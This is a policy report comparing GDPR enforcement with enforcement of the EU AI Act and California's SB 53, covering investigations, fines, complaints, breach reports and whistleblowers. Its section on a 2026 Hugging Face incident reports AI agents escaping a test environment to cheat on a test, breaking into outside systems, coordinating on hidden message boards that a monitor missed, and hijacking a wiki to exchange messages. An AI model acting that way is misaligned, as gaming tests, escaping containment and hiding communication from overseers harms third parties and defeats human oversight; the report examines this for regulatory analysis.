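# Lessons from GDPR enforcement for rules on how AI systems and their developers behave

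## How GDPR enforcement works and what behaviour-focused AI rules require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Since 25 May 2018 it has applied to organisations in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or track them. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the company or public body that decides why and how to use the data. Each member state has an independent regulator, the data protection authority (DPA), which can investigate controllers, order them to change what they do and fine them. The heads of these authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Board mainly gives guidance and leaves enforcement to the DPAs, but it can make binding decisions when they disagree over a cross-border case (Zhou, 2025, *From Data Processing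 to Artificial Intelligence*).

The EU's AI Act has no comparable enforcement history. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task) only on 2 August 2026. Several of the Act's rules are behaviour-focused, meaning that a breach depends on what a company or its AI system does, whatever the company's policies say. To enforce these rules, a regulator has to find out whether a company's practice matches its documents. Data protection authorities have been trying to do that for eight years, often with the same companies, so their experience is probably the closest guide to how AI regulators will fare.

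### One case from start to finish

In December 2018 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), the DPA for the many technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin, opened an investigation into WhatsApp. It did so on its own initiative, according to De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*, a law firm's note on the case. The DPC examined whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it passed to other Facebook companies. The DPC was the lead authority for WhatsApp's users across the EU under the one-stop-shop procedure.

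After gathering evidence and hearing the company, the DPC wrote a draft decision. Under the GDPR, a lead authority must show its draft to the other DPAs concerned, which then have four weeks to object. Several objected, the authorities failed to agree, and the dispute went to the EDPB. On 28 July 2021 the Board told the DPC to find additional violations and raise the fine substantially, as PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs* recounts. The DPC had proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Its final decision, in September 2021, set the fine at €225 million and added a reprimand and an order to correct the privacy information within three months. The fine, reprimand and order are all corrective measures, the general term for the binding outcomes of a case.

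Article 83 of the GDPR caps fines at two levels. The ceiling is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failures in record-keeping, security or breach notification (the duty to report lost or exposed data to the regulator). It rises to €20 million or 4% for violations of the law's basic principles, people's rights or the rules on sending data abroad. WhatsApp's failure to inform people fell under the higher ceiling.

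WhatsApp then challenged the Board's decision in the EU's General Court, which refused to hear the case because, in its view, only the DPC's final decision affected the company directly. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026. It held that the challenge was admissible and sent the case back for a ruling on the merits, according to its press release, *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). By then, more than seven years after the investigation began, no EU court had decided whether the Board was right. In *Court of Justice of the European Union Confirms Judicial Review* (2026), WSGR Data Advisor expects companies in later cases to litigate against both the Board in the General Court and the DPA in national courts.

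Payment is the last step, and in Ireland a company does not owe a fine until a court confirms it. By September 2026 the DPC had levied about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The WhatsApp fine alone is about eleven times that sum, so WhatsApp cannot have paid it in full.

For behaviour-focused rules, what happens to orders matters more than whether fines are paid, because an order is what makes a company act differently, though unpaid fines get most of the attention. In 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for transferring European users' data to China, where staff had accessed it remotely. It also ordered the company to suspend the transfers and bring its processing into compliance within six months. Irish Legal News' *High Court* report on the case explains that in Ireland an appeal automatically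 suspends the duty to pay a fine, but an order stays in force unless a court suspends it. TikTok asked the court to suspend the order. According to the High Court's 2025 judgment, it argued that compliance would cost billions of euros, most of which it could never recover if it won. The DPC responded that the rights of 159 million monthly users were at risk.

The court sided with TikTok in November 2025. It considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the damage to the company nearly impossible to quantify, RTÉ reported. The Supreme Court dismissed the DPC's appeal on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*. The High Court then ruled on the substance and upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law, as Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* explains. But it also told the DPC to reconsider the transfer ban,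 according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*. The transfers could therefore continue despite the findings against TikTok.

The WhatsApp and TikTok cases also differ in what the regulator had to find out. Officials could settle most of the WhatsApp case by comparing WhatsApp's privacy notices with the law, but in the TikTok case they needed to know where data went. TikTok had long maintained that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. According to The Next Web, it disclosed in 2025, more than three years into the investigation, that it had stored some there. The DPC learned of this gap between documented and actual practice from the company.

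### Documents, conduct and outputs

AI rules impose duties that need very different checks. Some require a company to produce a document, some to follow that document, and some to make its system's outputs meet a standard.

Duties to produce a document are the easiest to enforce. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help providers meet these duties voluntarily, includes a standard form for the documentation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A regulator can ask for any of these documents and check that it exists and covers the required points, but this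 check doesn't establish whether the contents are true.

GDPR experience is most directly relevant to the duty to act as the document says. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code commit to writing a safety and security framework and implementing it, for example by running the evaluations it describes at the stages it names. SB 53 makes a similar promise legally binding, since a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable to a penalty. The law also bans these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their implementation of the framework or compliance with it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

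Under this ban, the attorney general must prove that the developer's account of its conduct was materially wrong and that the good-faith exemption does not apply, but need not prove that anyone was harmed or that the framework was poor. The ban's weakness is that developers write their own frameworks. A framework that promises little is hard to break and easy to describe truthfully, so the rule may lead careful lawyers to write vague ones.

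The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a comparable mechanism to the AI Act in July 2026. A company under investigation over an AI system may offer commitments, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, can make them binding. Breaking a binding commitment is itself punishable, and the Office can reopen a case if the company gave it incomplete or misleading information. The Code of Practice is weaker. The same regulation describes such codes as having limited legal effect, and signing one creates no presumption that a company complies with the Act, although the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine.

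Some output duties are much harder to check than others. The AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio, video and text, and an inspector can check a single file for a mark. It is harder to check compliance with the ban, applicable from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The preamble to the July 2026 regulation, commonly called the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists refusal training, content filters and abuse detection among possible safeguards. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its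 likelihood. A regulator therefore has to reproduce the output and then judge the provider's engineering, so enforcing this output rule also involves assessing conduct.

The Code also includes a duty about model outputs, under which signatories promise technical safeguards against models unlawfully reproducing copyrighted training material. SB 53 has no duty about outputs, so a developer could follow its own framework fully, report on it honestly and still release a model that behaves badly in ways the framework doesn't cover.

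### When the AI Act applies, and what a breach can cost

The Digital Omnibus also delayed the rules on high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or credit scoring, or as a safety part of regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise the rules were both late. The European Commission's press release from the end of July, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives the same new dates as the amended law.

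| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original list of prohibited AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes and to mark AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual material and child abuse material; marking duty for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
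| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

Model providers had duties for a year before anyone could enforce them. The Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only since August 2026, as Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The wait for high-risk systems is longer than the table suggests, because most systems already on the market when those rules begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

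Responsibility for enforcement depends on the product. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, most systems that a company builds on its own group's models, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities handle most other systems. The Commission decides cases against model providers itself, without the referral to the EDPB that took place in the WhatsApp case. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

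| Breach | Ceiling, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| GDPR: records, security, breach notification | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| GDPR: basic principles, individual rights, transfers abroad | €20 million or 4% |
| AI Act, Article 99: prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |
| AI Act, Article 99: most other duties | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 99: misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
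| AI Act, Article 101: general-purpose model providers | €15 million or 3% |

The AI Act's maximum fine of 7%, which remains in the amended text of Article 99 reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, applies only to prohibited practices. Hickman and Jha (2024), in *The EU AI Act's enforcement provisions*, put that maximum at 1.75 times the GDPR's. A company that neglects its duties as a model provider risks up to 3%, less than the GDPR's upper tier, and the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider that supplies misleading information about a model also faces up to 3%, whereas Article 99 sets a maximum of 1% for the same conduct over an AI system. Given how late TikTok's correction came, the higher limit in Article 101 may prove one of the more useful provisions.

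For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can also charge periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company ignores an order.

### How far the comparison holds

The GDPR and the AI Act both require companies to document what they do, and both let regulators use that documentation as evidence. Soon after the GDPR took effect, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, predicted that companies' own records would supply proof of non-compliance and make abuses harder to hide. The AI Act relies on technical documentation in the same way. Both laws tie fines to turnover, and companies such as Google and Meta answer to the DPC for their data and to the AI Office for their models. Under either law, a company's records can prove a violation only if they are accurate.

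The GDPR protects a fundamental right of individuals, as Zhou observes, while the AI Act is a product safety law. Someone whose data a company has misused has a personal reason to complain, but a missing safety test may not give anyone in particular a reason to do so.

The larger difference is in what the regulator inspects. Data practices are fairly stable, and two inspectors who check on the same day where a company stores its files and how long it keeps them should report the same facts. An AI model's output varies with the wording of the request, with chance, and with instructions and filters that the provider can change overnight, so whether a system breaches a rule may depend on how often it produces a forbidden output. Suppose it does so once in 10,000 attempts of a certain kind. A tester who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a forbidden output even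 once, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If users make a million such attempts a day, the system produces about a hundred forbidden outputs daily.

This contrast is easy to overstate. The remote access in the TikTok case was no easier to see from outside than a model's workings. Many AI duties also concern facts that don't change, such as whether a developer ran the promised tests before release and what the results were. Lessons from GDPR enforcement apply almost unchanged to those duties, but much less well to rules about outputs.

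Long investigations make the output problem worse. The TikTok investigation took more than three and a half years to reach a decision, and developers commonly replace a model much sooner than that. The AI Office can act against a provider for up to five years after an infringement ends, even if the provider has retired the system. But to test the system again, officials would need the version that users had at the time, along with its filters and settings. The Office can order companies to retain "all data and documents" it considers necessary for checking compliance, but the provision does not specify whether that includes a working copy of the model.

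## What starts an investigation

The Irish DPC opened both the WhatsApp and the TikTok cases on its own initiative. But most of the information that reaches a data protection authority comes from people with complaints, campaign groups, companies reporting their own incidents, journalists and occasionally employees. These groups notice different problems, so a regulator that relies heavily on one of them will keep finding the same kind of breach and missing others.

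### Complaints

Anyone who thinks a company has mishandled their data can complain to a DPA free of charge. The DPA must look into the complaint and report back within three months, and a complainant who hears nothing can go to court. According to the European Commission's 2024 report on the GDPR, DPAs receive more than 100,000 complaints a year.

Complaints can expose a practice that the complainants know nothing about. In October 2025 the Dutch authority fined the credit reference company Experian €2.7 million after an investigation that began with complaints from the public. For example, new energy suppliers had asked some of these people for large deposits because of their credit scores. Experian had built a database of people's debts and payment habits from public registers and data that telecoms and energy companies supplied. The authority found that Experian had not properly informed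 the people in the database and could not justify collecting so much about them. Experian accepted the fine, stopped its credit reporting in the Netherlands and promised to delete the database.

The complainants knew about the deposit, but finding the database took an investigation. Complaints can expose a hidden practice this way only when it visibly affects someone. If Experian's clients had used the scores only to decide who saw which advertisement, probably nobody would have complained.

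Some investigations start with complaints from campaign groups. The GDPR allows non-profit organisations to complain on people's behalf, and the best known of them, the Vienna group noyb, filed its first complaints on the day the law took effect. One of these, together with a complaint from the French group La Quadrature du Net, led the French authority to fine Google €50 million in January 2019 over how it informed people and obtained their consent for personalised advertising. Groups like noyb have lawyers, choose cases that affect millions of people and don't need to have been harmed themselves. But they mostly work from what a company shows the public, such as privacy notices and consent screens. To learn what happens on the company's servers, they usually have to request a copy of someone's data and rely on the company's answer.

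### Breach notifications

A company has 72 hours to notify its DPA of a data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts the average at 443 notifications a day in the year to 27 January 2026, up 22% from 363 the year before and above 400 for the first time. The law firm is unsure why, but suggests that more cyberattacks and other new laws requiring incident reports may have contributed. The average is an estimate, since some countries publish no figures and many supplied data for only part of the year.

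Notifications can reveal things that no outsider could find. In 2019 Meta told the DPC that it had been storing some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems, and in 2024 the DPC fined it €91 million. But the duty to notify covers accidents and attacks, so a company that deliberately uses data for a purpose nobody agreed to doesn't have to report it. Companies also can't report leaks they haven't noticed.

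In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies notify DPAs only of breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, and that they have 96 hours to do so, using one EU portal and a common form. DLA Piper considers the change understandable because notifications have "inundated" the authorities. But a run of small incidents, each harmless by itself, can show a regulator that a company's security is poor, and under the proposal the company would decide which of them to report.

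This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that became law in July 2026. It was still a bill at the start of 2026, and DLA Piper expected it to change in that year's negotiations between the Commission, Parliament and member states. In *Clarity in action*, its annual report for 2025, the EDPB welcomes the debate on simplification but warns that simplification must not turn into deregulation.

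### Own-initiative work, the press and insiders

DPAs had opened more than 20,000 own-initiative investigations by November 2023, or about 3,600 a year, according to the Commission's 2024 report. These are the only investigations that can start when nobody outside the company has noticed anything, but the regulator must decide where to look and needs staff who aren't busy with complaints.

Authorities would probably find many GDPR violations if they looked. In a survey that noyb published in January 2024, 74% of more than 1,000 data protection professionals said that an authority visiting an average company would find relevant violations. The respondents chose to take part and noyb has an interest in the answer, but the respondents' job is to keep companies compliant, so they had little reason to exaggerate their own failures.

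Journalists and employees can direct a regulator to the right company. For years, managers at an H&M service centre in Nuremberg kept notes on their staff's illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. In October 2019 a configuration error made the notes accessible to the whole company for a few hours. The Hamburg DPA learned of this from press reports and ordered H&M to freeze the drive that held them. H&M handed over about 60 gigabytes of data, witnesses confirmed the practice, and the DPA fined the company €35.3 million in 2020. A request for H&M's privacy policy would not have revealed the notes. The investigation also depended on a lucky error and on the regulator acting before anyone could delete the notes.

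There appears to be no EU-wide count of investigations that began with an article or a tip, so nobody can say how typical the H&M case is.

### How many reports end in a fine

Companies send 443 breach notifications a day, or about 162,000 a year. Complaints bring the total to at least 262,000 reports a year. Counts of fines vary by source. The Commission's 2024 report, which uses the authorities' own figures, gives more than 6,680 fines up to November 2023. The law firm CMS, whose GDPR Enforcement Tracker collects published fines, had counted 2,245 by March 2025.

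| | Period and area | Approximate number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notifications | Year to January 2026, European Economic Area and UK | 162,000 |
| Complaints | Commission's 2024 report, EU | More than 100,000 |
| Own-initiative investigations | May 2018 to November 2023, EU | 3,600 |
| Fines, authorities' own count | May 2018 to November 2023, EU | 1,200 |
| Fines, published cases | May 2018 to March 2025, CMS tracker | 330 |

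There are fewer than five fines for every thousand reports by the authorities' count, and about one by the published count. The counts differ partly because some authorities treat fines as confidential, as DLA Piper notes.

Both ratios are rough. The figures cover different years and countries, and a fine often comes years after the report that led to it. A single large leak may produce one notification and hundreds of complaints. Many notifications describe no violation, because a company with good security can still suffer an attack. Neither ratio can be used to estimate the probability of detection, because both leave out unreported breaches.

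noyb reached a similar result by another route. Using EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023, it calculated that 1.3% of cases before the DPAs ended in a fine. Dividing the authorities' 1,200 fines a year by complaints alone gives about the same percentage. noyb takes this as evidence that the authorities are unwilling to enforce the law.

DPAs reply that they resolve many cases without a fine, by settling the complaint or getting the company to correct the problem. The Commission's figures partly support them. More than 20,000 complaints ended in a settlement, and in 2022 the German authorities alone issued 3,261 decisions with a corrective measure. A quick settlement may well be the better result for the person who complained.

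Settling a complaint may get the complainant's data deleted, but it is less useful for finding out what the company does. Under Irish law, a settled complaint counts as withdrawn. Unless the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opens a separate investigation, it makes no finding about whether the company treats everyone else the same way.

### Who can report to the AI Office

The AI Office has set up reporting channels that resemble those of the DPAs. According to the European Commission, anyone can use a Complaint Tool to report providers of the AI systems that the Office supervises. People who work with providers of systems or general-purpose models can use a Whistleblower Tool. Downstream providers, which are companies that build products on someone else's model, have a channel for reporting that model's provider. The Office promises to keep all of these reports confidential. The Act also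 lets a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts send the Office formal alerts about risky models.

These complaints carry less weight than complaints under the GDPR. National market surveillance authorities have to take them into account, but the Act gives complainants no right to a progress report or to sue if an authority doesn't respond. The public tool is also for complaints about AI systems, not models, so a complaint that a developer skipped a promised safety test on a model is outside its stated scope. Members of the public would also rarely be able to find out that a test had been skipped.

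Downstream providers are better placed to notice when a model behaves differently from its description, since they use it every day and receive technical information about it. But they might not report a supplier they depend on. They also cannot see what happened before release, such as which tests the developer ran.

An investigation can also start with a report from the developer itself. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as having systemic risk, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 only China and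 the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but it will have little effect until the rules for those systems start in December 2027.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of the reporting duty came in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they had escaped from a closed test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure,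 carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

The models were trying to cheat on a test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then tried to get the answers stored at Hugging Face.

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises further details that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference in August. Several copies of a model had turned an internal software tool into a message board, where they shared ways to get around the restrictions. OpenAI wiped the board and closed the flaws, but a copy that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The monitoring system meant to catch such behaviour missed the coordination, which came to light about two months later, after unusually heavy traffic from the models caused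 an outage.

Accounts differ on how the authorities found out. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to Stan. But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. (Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests.) Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also says OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office.

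Both statements can be true if Benifei was speaking for Parliament or the public. The official gave no date and had an interest in showing that the rules worked. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so "before public" presumably means before OpenAI's post of 21 July. On this evidence, the AI Office most likely learned of OpenAI's role from a notification. In practice, this differs little from learning of it through the blog post, because OpenAI wrote both. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology companies, points out that nearly everything known about the incident comes from the company that caused it.

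In two other incidents, the developer was slower. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. A Commission spokesman then said that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when it was filed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) also says he confirmed the report. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but the spokesman's statement is better evidence because he made it on the record and two outlets carried it.

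The other incident concerned RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

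OpenAI may not have broken any rule by staying silent, since the AI Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that there is no clear deadline for reporting an agent that misbehaves without doing measurable damage. Under the GDPR, a company must at least consider whether an accident puts people at risk and report it unless that is unlikely, but the AI Act has no such default in favour of reporting.

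The incidents led to formal action. By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying the Euronews report, says the AI Office found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and asked both about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

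### Incidents in unreleased models

Küsters argues that the next incident of this kind might not be reportable. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development until a model goes on the market or into service. The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55, applies to providers of models already on the market. Developers run their most demanding tests before release, so an accident during those tests falls outside the reporting duty just when a model's abilities are least understood. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model it never released. Küsters concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the attack to the AI Office.

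He is probably wrong about this incident. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as DIGITAL SME notes, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, also consider the incident reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the research model, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

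The Act can be read more broadly in two ways. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a model that is attacking another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions, whatever its developer intended. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. The Commission argues that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Act's preamble partly supports this, since it exempts purely internal use only where that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

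The Commission intends to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this does not give companies enough legal certainty, and that the law would need changing if the exemption turned out to be broad. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were still disputing the Act's reach in mid-October. Guidance stating that developers must report any escape by a model into outside systems, whether or not the model has been released, would remove most of the doubt without a court ruling. Until then, a developer has a respectable legal argument for staying silent about an unreleased model.

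### Insiders at AI companies

If the developer doesn't report an incident and no outsider notices it, only the developer's employees know about it. The AI Office opened its Whistleblower Tool in November 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. During an investigation the Commission can also interview a company's staff (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), but this helps only if they are willing to talk.

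A dispute at OpenAI may have made them less willing. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

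The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

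Public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company can have good reasons for rules on sensitive information, but it can also use those rules against people who embarrass it. Colleagues deciding whether to report something can't tell which is happening either, so the safest choice for them is to say less to outsiders.

The law would not necessarily protect employees who took a concern to an evaluator. EU rules protect people who report within their organisation or to a competent authority, and those who go public under certain conditions. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. An evaluator such as METR is a private organisation and fits none of these categories. An employee who reports to one may therefore have less protection than an employee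 who goes straight to the regulator, even when working with that evaluator is part of the job.

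## How data protection authorities find out what companies really do

An authority learns where to look from a complaint or a tip. Article 58 of the GDPR gives it wide powers to investigate. The authority can audit a company, order it to supply information, and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. When it sends a questionnaire, it relies almost entirely on the company's word, but it hardly relies on that at all when it searches the company's database.

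### Questionnaires and the 2025 erasure action

Each year the EDPB coordinates a joint check by national authorities on a single topic. The 2025 topic was the right to erasure, which lets people have their data deleted in certain circumstances. 32 authorities asked organisations how they handle deletion requests, and 764 organisations replied. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average" and a few as "high", according to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026).

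These ratings rest largely on what the organisations wrote about themselves. Some authorities asked for internal procedures and compared them with the answers, but others did not. A few, including Finland's and Bulgaria's, let organisations reply anonymously, which may have made the answers franker but prevented the authorities from following them up.

The authorities had contacted 7,943 organisations, so fewer than one in ten replied. Four authorities that wrote to very large numbers of organisations had response rates of between 0.6% and 14%, while the others doing voluntary fact-finding reached at least 60%. The nine authorities that ran formal investigations did not have this problem. The EDPB suggests several reasons for the low response, including that some organisations had no procedure for deletion requests and that some feared an investigation. If so, the organisations with the worst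 practices were the least likely to reply, and "average" overstates how well the whole group complied.

Most of those that replied had received no deletion requests in the previous two years, so their answers described what they would do if they received one.

The questionnaire still exposed some violations, mainly where organisations didn't realise they were admitting to one. Many excluded backups from deletion by default and gave no justification. One believed that personal data in emails didn't count. Others considered a deletion request fulfilled once the person had closed an account or deleted an app, even though the data stayed in their internal systems. A questionnaire is quite good at finding such misunderstandings because the company has no reason to hide them.

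A questionnaire is much less likely to catch a company that knows the right answers. A company with a written procedure, a responsible employee and a deadline can answer nearly every question satisfactorily, whether or not anyone deletes anything. The first problem on the EDPB's list, which 17 authorities raised, was that organisations had no internal procedure or an incomplete one, and an organisation can fix that by writing a document. The EDPB acknowledges that the GDPR doesn't explicitly require such a procedure, but argues that having one helps organisations respond on time and treat people consistently.

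The formal investigations offer some support for the overall rating. The authorities that ran them each examined three to nine organisations, and reported that organisations usually acted on requests and that most refusals were justified. But an investigator can be sure that a company deleted someone's data only by searching the systems and backups that held it.

The coordinated action for 2026 covers the duty to inform people about the use of their data, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose*. Authorities can partly check compliance with that duty by reading privacy notices, but they can't tell from reading them whether the notices are true.

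### Document requests and the TikTok case

Documents a company wrote before an investigation are better evidence than answers it writes during one. They show what it promised, what it knew and what it failed to consider. The TikTok investigation shows what a regulator can learn from such documents, and what they can miss.

The Irish DPC opened its investigation of TikTok on 14 September 2021 (Data Protection Commission, 2025). TikTok told the regulator that European users' data was stored in the United States and Singapore, and that staff in China only had remote access to it.

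The location of the servers was central to TikTok's defence. In its own assessment of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law, TikTok acknowledged that parts fell short of EU standards. But it argued that the Chinese authorities had no legal right to demand data stored outside China, an argument that would fail for any data stored inside the country.

The DPC established one violation by reading TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy, which did not name China as a destination for data or mention that staff there could access it remotely. TikTok disclosed both in a new policy in December 2022, and the DPC accepted that this ended the violation, although staff in China could still access the data.

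The more serious violation concerned the transfers themselves. The GDPR requires a company to verify and demonstrate that data it sends abroad has essentially the same protection as in the EU. The DPC concluded that TikTok had not done so, again relying partly on the company's own documents, including its assessment of Chinese law. The DPC didn't have to prove that the Chinese authorities had obtained anyone's data. Placing the burden of proof on the company lets a regulator reach a finding without knowing everything that happened.

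The DPC sent its provisional findings to TikTok on 17 May 2023 and its draft decision to the other authorities on 21 February 2025. That month, TikTok discovered that some European data had been stored on servers in China after all. It told the DPC in April and said it had since deleted the data, according to the regulator's announcement of the fine (Data Protection Commission (2025)). The DPC made its final decision on 30 April. Of the €530 million fine, €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million for the privacy policy.

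The decision covered only remote access, because that was the only kind of transfer TikTok had told the DPC about. TikTok corrected its inaccurate statement too late to change the scope of the case, so the DPC had to open a second investigation in July 2025. It covers whether the storage was lawful and whether TikTok met its duty to cooperate with the regulator, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers* (2025). The DPC does not appear to have announced an outcome.

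The GDPR sets a lower maximum fine for breaching the duty to cooperate with the regulator than for making an unlawful data transfer. On paper, then, giving the regulator a wrong account of a transfer is a less serious violation than making an unlawful one.

TikTok may not have lied. The DPC expressed "deep concern" about the inaccurate information but did not, in its published summary, accuse the company of intending to mislead. A company with a large, frequently changing set of servers may not know where all its data is, so it can sincerely give a regulator wrong answers. If that happened here, heavier penalties for lying would not have helped, and someone would have had to check the servers.

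### Interviews, inspections and the Vodafone case

In interviews, officials can ask several people the same question before they have agreed on an answer. Staff who do the work often describe it differently from the managers who wrote the policy. On-site inspections also let officials see what is in the building and on the screens. At H&M in Nuremberg, the contents of a frozen drive and the accounts of witnesses proved the case.

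A company that knows the date of a visit can choose and brief the staff who speak to inspectors, and decide which system to demonstrate. Inspectors can also mistake a well-designed process for one that works. According to PPC Land's *BfDI fines Vodafone 45 million euros over eSIM and partner fraud gaps*, Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, checked several telecoms companies in 2025. One large provider had set up its data retention rules correctly, but the BfDI found several smaller failures when it looked more closely at how the provider deleted data.

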